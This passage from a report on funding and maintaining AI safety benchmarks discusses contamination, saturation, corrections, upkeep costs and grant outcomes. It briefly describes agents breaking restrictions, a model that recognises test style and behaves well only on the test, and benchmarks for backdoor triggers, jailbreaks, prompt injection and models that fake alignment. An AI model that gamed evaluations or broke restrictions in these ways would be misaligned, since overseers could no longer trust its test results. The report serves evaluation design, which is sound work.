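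OpenAI worried that Astra might have learned about the old flaws in training, so it built another version of ExploitBench from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. Old flaws are safer to publish because software makers have usually fixed them, but they are also more likely to be in a model's training data. A benchmark of recent flaws avoids this problem for a few months and then needs replacing.

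For mathematics, Epoch used problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) consists of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and it requires proofs that a computer can check. Astra solved two with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by late October. It publishes the date of each solution so that readers can compare it with a model's training cutoff.

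Even an open problem can have a partial answer in the literature. On the original Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one problem with the help of a 2011 paper that the problem's author hadn't known about. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from repeating a published solution to combining known results in ways that count as real research.

OffLimits can't use unsolved problems, because its agents must be able to finish every job. But it can record when each family became public and report separate scores for families that appeared after a model's training cutoff.

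### What a near-perfect safety score means

A score of 100% on a capability test such as ExploitBench still shows that the model can do everything the test requires, so the model is at least that dangerous. But the test can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous.

A near-perfect score on a test of tendencies is harder to interpret. Suppose three models each break restrictions in 1% of trials on the public OffLimits families, and the team also tests them on the held-out families and on some new ones that look very different. The rates below are invented and leave out sampling error.

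| Model | Public families | Held-out families | New, different-looking families | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 2% | It respects restrictions like these |
| B | 1% | 12% | 13% | It trained on the public tasks |
| C | 1% | 2% | 12% | It learned or recognises this style of test |

Model B may have learned something useful in training, but only about situations close to the public tasks. Model C is the most worrying, because an ordinary held-out set wouldn't expose it.

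### Correcting a benchmark after release

Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath is a good example of how to fix a benchmark in public. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned readers in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that corrected scores would follow. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had looked for errors, and mathematicians then checked the problems individually.

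Epoch released version 2 on 12 June, after correcting 135 of the original 350 problems and removing 12 (42% in total). It also published the number of changes in each part of the benchmark and kept version 1 online, so readers can see what the earlier scores referred to.

Scores from the two versions can't be compared directly, because a wrong answer key marks correct answers as failures. Suppose a model can solve 21 of the 43 problems that remain in Tier 4, and version 1 had the wrong answer for six of those 21. If the model got no credit for the seven problems that Epoch later removed, it would score 15 out of 50 (30%) on version 1 and 21 out of 43 (49%) on version 2, a rise of 19 points without any change in the model.

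The jump from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 83% therefore reflects both better models and corrections to the benchmark. Most of the rise since launch must still come from better models, because even if the best model of July 2025 had been right about all 12 of the corrected Tier 4 problems, it would have scored only about 35% on version 2.

OffLimits should have a version number that changes whenever a task, the harness or the grader does, and every published score should include it. If only the grader has changed, the team can regrade its stored logs without running the tasks again. If the team has rewritten a task, it needs five new runs of that task per model, which costs about $10 per model at $2 a run. If the harness has changed, the team has to rerun all 300 tasks at $3,000 per model, so it might do this for three or four older models and mark the other old scores as not comparable.

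### Old models and the cost of upkeep

The team can do those reruns only while the old models are available. Anthropic offers certain retired models only in special cases and at the standard price, so a full OffLimits rerun would cost the team about $3,000 in cash. It is safer to run the current version on a model before the company retires it, and to keep the complete logs. The team should also include at least one model with public weights, which it can rerun as long as it has suitable hardware.

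Upkeep can cost more than half as much as building the benchmark. In a typical year, the OffLimits team might spend:

- $30,000 on running ten new models
- $5,000 on checking the grader against a sample of logs from each
- $12,000 on three new families to replace ones that have leaked or become too easy
- $40,000 on an engineer for one day a week

This comes to $87,000, compared with $157,000 for the original benchmark. A one-year grant covers none of this after the year ends. Research credits could cover some of the runs on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and a Kaggle grant could cover runs on the public families, but neither pays the engineer or the people who write new tasks.

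The team should therefore ask for funding for a second year of upkeep in its first proposal, or arrange in advance for a university or research institute to take over. If it can't get either, it could test three new models a year and add no families, which would cost about $10,000 and take whatever time the engineer can spare. Funders who want a benchmark to inform decisions about releasing models should expect to pay for more than that.

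### When to withdraw a benchmark

A team should withdraw a benchmark when its faults could change the conclusions and nobody can fix them. Epoch kept FrontierMath despite errors in 42% of its problems because it could call on mathematicians to correct them. OpenAI stopped recommending two SWE-bench tests after finding many faulty tasks in its audits. A small team with no money left should do the same as soon as it learns of serious faults, even if it can't say how many there are.

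Contamination is a good reason to withdraw a benchmark when the held-out tasks have leaked, or when several models do much better on the public tasks than on the held-out ones. In the second case, the team can stop reporting the public score and keep reporting the held-out one. If published tasks turn out to help attackers, the team should take them down immediately, though copies will probably remain.

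A team should handle a saturated benchmark differently depending on what it measures. Once the best models all score close to 100% on a capability test, the team should stop using it to rank them and direct readers to a harder one. A test of tendencies on which every model scores near 0% is still worth running if it costs little to run, because a later model may behave worse.

When a team withdraws a benchmark, it should leave the safe tasks, the logs and the old scores online, with the date and reason for the withdrawal at the top of the page. It should also tell any company or government that uses the score in its safety rules.

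## Choosing proposals and judging a programme's results

With $3 million, a funder could make 3,000 awards of $1,000 in credits, pay for about 19 benchmarks that each had the same budget as OffLimits, or support one very large benchmark. The funder first has to decide what makes a proposal good. Later it has to find out whether the money made a difference, which funders have rarely tried to do in public.

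### Three sets of criteria

Anthropic published ten principles of good evaluations with its 2024 funding initiative. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, set five requirements and a few optional extras in its 2025 call for capability evaluations. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) drew up 46 criteria for judging existing benchmarks, after reviewing the literature and interviewing more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers.

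| | Anthropic | Open Philanthropy | BetterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of tasks** | Prefers 1,000 or 10,000 to 100 | No stated preference | Not scored |
| **Difficulty** | Expert level, or relevant to its higher safety levels | Hard for world-class experts, who may need days | Not scored |
| **Validity** | A high score should convince experts that a major incident is possible | Scores should match real-world performance | Scores the definition and reasoning, not whether the test works |
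| **Contamination** | Tasks kept out of training data where possible | Private tasks, with the gap in scores reported | Identifiers or encryption |
| **Human baseline** | Often useful | A bonus | Scored |
| **Statistical uncertainty** | Not mentioned | Part of good scientific practice | Scored |

All three favour clear documentation, protection against contamination and comparisons with human performance. Anthropic and Open Philanthropy both recommend Inspect, the AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, which saves other teams from building a new harness.

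They differ most over size and difficulty. Anthropic prefers more tasks "all else equal", though it also values small sets of high quality. Larger sets usually involve trade-offs, including the cost of having experts attempt the tasks. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs two working days per task, one attempt at each task costs $160,000 for a set of 100 and $16 million for a set of 10,000.

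Reuel and colleagues also discuss the goal of a benchmark reliably detecting a 1% improvement, but they don't score it because its usefulness depends on the context. Under the earlier assumptions for comparing two models on the same independent tasks, distinguishing a 20% violation rate from a 19% one would take about 12,000 tasks.

The number of tasks a benchmark needs depends on the claim it has to support. A funder that wants to rank models or track a violation rate needs many tasks, but one that wants to know whether a dangerous capability exists can learn a lot from a few hard ones. If an agent completes eight of 40 hacking tasks that take experts days, the result is alarming even though the margin of error on its success rate is about ±12 percentage points.

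Anthropic's test of validity is the most useful for a funder, partly because Anthropic admits how often evaluations fail it. When models scored highly, experts usually realised that the score wasn't enough to worry them. A funder can guard against this by asking applicants to state in advance which score would justify stronger safeguards, and by asking two outside experts whether they agree.

### BetterBench and later evidence

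Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on each criterion, giving 15 points if a benchmark fully met it, 10 if it partly did, 5 if its developers only mentioned the issue and 0 otherwise. The average was 10.8 for design but 6.2 for implementation, which covers working code and access to the tasks. Seventeen had no easy script for replicating the original results, and 14 had neither repeated runs nor a measure of uncertainty. MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had the lowest overall score at 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Companies reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

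Those scores describe the field in 2024. The method also gives every criterion equal weight, so adding a contact address counts as much as involving experts. Reuel and colleagues concede that developers could raise their scores by doing the easy things first. They also don't assess whether a benchmark measures what it should, because that would take specialists in each field. The newer checklist from Yu and colleagues marks items by the effort they need, which helps a team plan, but a funder can't use it to see which items matter most.

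Later findings on code are no better. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks published between late 2022 and late 2024. Two researchers independently tried to run each available set of code for up to four hours, and the study kept the better result. Only 39% ran without modification, and 16% had flawless installation guides. Some developers hadn't specified which version of OpenAI's software library their code needed, so the code stopped working when the library changed. Users who repair such code in different ways may get different scores from the same benchmark.

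A funder can prevent much of this by holding back the last payment until an outsider has run the benchmark on a clean machine. It should also ask for complete logs. Li and colleagues released the scripts and score summaries from the comparison of agent-safety benchmarks described earlier, but not the original logs, which came to only about 700 megabytes.

### Scoring two proposals

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two proposals. The first is OffLimits, with 300 agent tasks and a budget of $157,000. The second, RuleQuiz, is a hypothetical set of 10,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives a long workplace policy and asks which of four actions the policy forbids. An AI model drafts the questions, and people spend six minutes checking each one at $40 an hour, which costs $40,000. Running ten models once on the full set, at 3 cents a question, adds $3,000.

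A reviewer might score them out of ten like this:

| | OffLimits | RuleQuiz | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Validity** | 8 | 3 | OffLimits records what agents do; RuleQuiz records what models know |
| **Cost** | 4 | 8 | RuleQuiz costs about a quarter as much |
| **Difficulty** | 5 | 7 | The best models break few OffLimits restrictions but get 40% of RuleQuiz wrong |

The winner depends on the weights:

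| Validity / cost / difficulty | OffLimits | RuleQuiz |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.7 | **6.0** |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | **6.6** | 4.8 |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 5.0 | **6.8** |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 5.4 | **6.4** |

If cost and difficulty are weighted equally, OffLimits ranks first only when validity gets more than 37.5% of the total weight. Small disagreements between reviewers can also affect the result. If another reviewer gave OffLimits 7 for validity and RuleQuiz 4, the threshold would rise to 50%.

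Equal weights here let a low price and hard questions make up for measuring the wrong thing. RuleQuiz is hard because the policies are long, and that difficulty has little to do with whether an agent would obey them. It makes more sense to set a minimum for validity, such as 5 out of 10, and compare only the proposals that reach it. Open Philanthropy did something similar by separating necessary criteria from optional ones.

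The published criteria would also favour different proposals. Anthropic's preferences for volume and ease of use favour RuleQuiz, while its preferences for varied formats and realistic threats favour OffLimits. Open Philanthropy's call would have ruled out RuleQuiz as well as OffLimits, because RuleQuiz doesn't test agents. Once both benchmarks existed, RuleQuiz might well score higher than OffLimits on BetterBench, because a multiple-choice test is much easier to replicate.

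### Ways to award the money

Small credits favour researchers who already have an idea, a working harness and a salary. A funder loses little money when a project fails, and can support people whom a grant committee would overlook. But credits pay for running models rather than writing tasks, so they encourage benchmarks that take little work to write. The field already has plenty of those. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and concludes that having more of them doesn't automatically produce more reliable evidence. Reviewing applications can also take a lot of staff time. If a funder approves one application in three and spends half an hour on each, making 3,000 awards takes 4,500 hours.

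Large grants can pay for experts, engineers and upkeep. They go to teams with a strong record and a persuasive proposal, which may put newcomers at a disadvantage. A large grant becomes an expensive failure if the team is late or if models become too capable for the test before it is ready. A three-year project is a risky way to build a hard benchmark, since AI solved the problems in FrontierMath's top tier in about 14 months.

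Prizes let judges examine a finished benchmark instead of a proposal, so the funder never pays for work that doesn't arrive. But they reward teams that could afford to do the work anyway. SafeBench received nearly 100 submissions for its $250,000 in prizes, an average of about $2,500 per submission, which is too little to persuade a team to spend $157,000 on OffLimits. AgentDojo, one of the winners, had already appeared at a leading conference in 2024, according to the prize announcement by Invariant Labs, one of its developers. The prize therefore can't have paid for the original work, though it may have brought the benchmark more users.

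Paying by milestone limits a funder's loss if a project goes wrong, but it also encourages teams to produce more of whatever the milestones count. If the funder pays per task, teams have a reason to write as many tasks as possible. For OffLimits, a funder could give $20,000 in advance for a pilot, $107,000 in instalments as outside reviewers accept each batch of tasks, and $30,000 for the final runs once the grader has passed its check. The advance would allow teams without savings to apply.

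Some contests combine these methods. DARPA, a US defence research agency, gave seven finalists $2 million each before the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, and four AI companies each contributed more than $1 million in model credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that every team in an Amazon contest to attack and defend AI coding models got $250,000 and cloud credits, and the winners got more. Both contests were for building tools or models, but a funder could use the same design to have several teams build pilots before paying for one full benchmark.

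### What the programmes have produced

SafeBench has a clear list of results. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* names eight winners, which the judges chose for the clarity of their safety assessment, the benefit of progress on them and the ease of measuring it. First prizes of $50,000 went to:

- Cybench, with 40 professional-level hacking tasks
- AgentDojo, with 97 tasks and more than 600 security tests for agents that handle untrusted data
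- BackdoorLLM, which tests attacks that plant hidden triggers in models

Five benchmarks won the second prizes of $20,000 each. CVE-Bench covers attacks against web applications, JailBreakV covers jailbreaks of models that accept images, and Poser covers ways to detect models that only pretend to be aligned. The Situational Awareness Dataset has over 13,000 questions about what models know about themselves, and BioLP-bench covers finding errors in laboratory protocols. The judges evidently rewarded both small and large benchmarks. A prize doesn't guarantee sound grading, since CVE-Bench had the grading faults described earlier.

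Open Philanthropy's two calls for benchmarks led to at least eight grants, worth about $12.5 million in total. The largest is a three-year grant for a benchmark covering every stage of a cyberattack, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*. Good Ventures is a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

| Recipient | Amount | What the benchmark tests | Source |
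|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | $3,390,000 | Complete cyberattacks | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Hacking by AI agents | Good Ventures |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, repeating and conducting research | Open Philanthropy |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research | Good Ventures |
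| Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | Office and software work on the web | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge in America | $517,693 | Data science | Open Philanthropy |
| Daniel Kang | $265,000 | Hacking by AI agents | Good Ventures |

Four of the eight projects, with about 70% of the money, measure hacking ability. Hacking is a real danger, but it is also unusually easy to grade, since a program can often check whether an attack worked. The web and data science projects measure general usefulness more than danger.

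Listing what company support has produced is much harder. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's programme description lists the benchmarks built with the company's research credits. Governments have funded benchmarks and built their own, such as RepliBench, the British institute's test of whether AI systems can replicate themselves.

### Two benchmarks from grant to government test

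Cybench shows how hard it is to credit a benchmark to a single programme. Stanford's grant dates from July 2024 and the *Cybench* (2024) paper from August, so much of the first version probably existed before the money arrived. Percy Liang led the funded project and also helped to supervise Cybench, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. The grant page doesn't name Cybench, but Coefficient Giving counts it among the benchmarks funded by its 2023 call. SafeBench then gave it a prize in April 2025, so two programmes can claim it as a success.

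The British and American AI safety institutes used Cybench in their pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and Anthropic has also used it to evaluate models. This is a very direct route from a grant to safety testing. Still, Coefficient Giving points out that Cybench tests only a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability. It doesn't directly test whether a model can find the unknown flaws that elite attackers look for.

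LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, came from the same call, and the two institutes used it in the same tests. It may not have stayed useful for long. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human performance in two of five categories, and in early 2025 Coefficient Giving was already citing it as close to saturation.

Both benchmarks reached the people who test models, but they may not have influenced a decision. A funder should ask the institutes and companies whether any score led to stronger safeguards, a delay or further tests.

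### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of AI companies' safety practices. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven independent experts graded the domains they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades.

Support for outside safety research is one of four indicators in the Existential Safety domain. It is not graded separately, so the domain grades below also reflect the other three indicators.

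| Company | Overall | Existential Safety | Support for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Credits, fellowships and mentors; deeper access for a few partners |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Credits, mentors and $7.5 million for the Alignment Project; deeper access for trusted assessors |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Mentors; reportedly a fund of $5–15 million a year |
| Meta | D+ | F | No grants; early access for some evaluators |
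| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | No grants; public weights |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | F | F | No grants; public weights |
| xAI | F | F | None found |

A company with a low grade can still be useful to benchmark builders. DeepSeek failed overall, but it publishes copies of its models saved during training as well as the final weights. The Google DeepMind fund needs checking before anyone plans around it, because the Future of Life Institute's source is an outside website, and in its 2025 comparison the institute had found only mentoring at Google DeepMind.

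The index has other weaknesses. It relies on public information and company statements that the institute can't independently verify, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The experts chose their own weights within each domain. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The letter grades are also a little uncertain, as OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the main table and a C+ in the text. The index is a fair guide to what each company offers, but it doesn't measure how many useful benchmarks resulted.

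### What programmes should publish

Acceptance rates are the easiest gap to fill. Anthropic doesn't publish one for its credits, and Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published one for its benchmark calls, though it has released such figures in other fields. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports 474 applications, 111 detailed reviews and 28 grants. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Giving RFP* (Basnak, 2025) reports that an earlier call for charity fundraisers drew 40 applications, of which 11 were funded, and explains why some promising ones were rejected. Applicants to a benchmark programme would benefit from the same kind of explanation, which needn't identify anyone.

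Outputs matter more than acceptance rates. For each round, a programme could publish:

- how many funded benchmarks came out, and how late
- how many an outsider could run without changing the code
- the share of tasks with serious faults in an independent audit
- which companies and governments used each benchmark, and for what decisions
- how long each one continued to separate the best models
- the full cost of each benchmark still in use after two years

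Citations are a poor measure of a programme's results. Chu and colleagues found that researchers cited safety benchmarks more often when the authors were prominent and the code ran easily, but not when the code was better written. A funder that judged its programme by citations would therefore come to favour prominent researchers.

None of these figures shows what would have happened without the programme. To estimate that, a funder could follow the best applicants it rejected. Suppose it gives 20 teams $150,000 each, and 15 of them release a sound benchmark within two years. The funder has spent $200,000 per benchmark released. But if ten of the 20 best rejected teams also release one using other money, the programme may have added only five benchmarks, at $600,000 each.

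Even this estimate probably overstates the programme's effect, because the funder chose the proposals it thought were strongest. The funder could make the comparison fair by drawing lots among proposals too close to rank. It would still need to keep the same records for several rounds, because one round with 20 teams in each group leaves a margin of error of about ±29 points on the 25-point difference.
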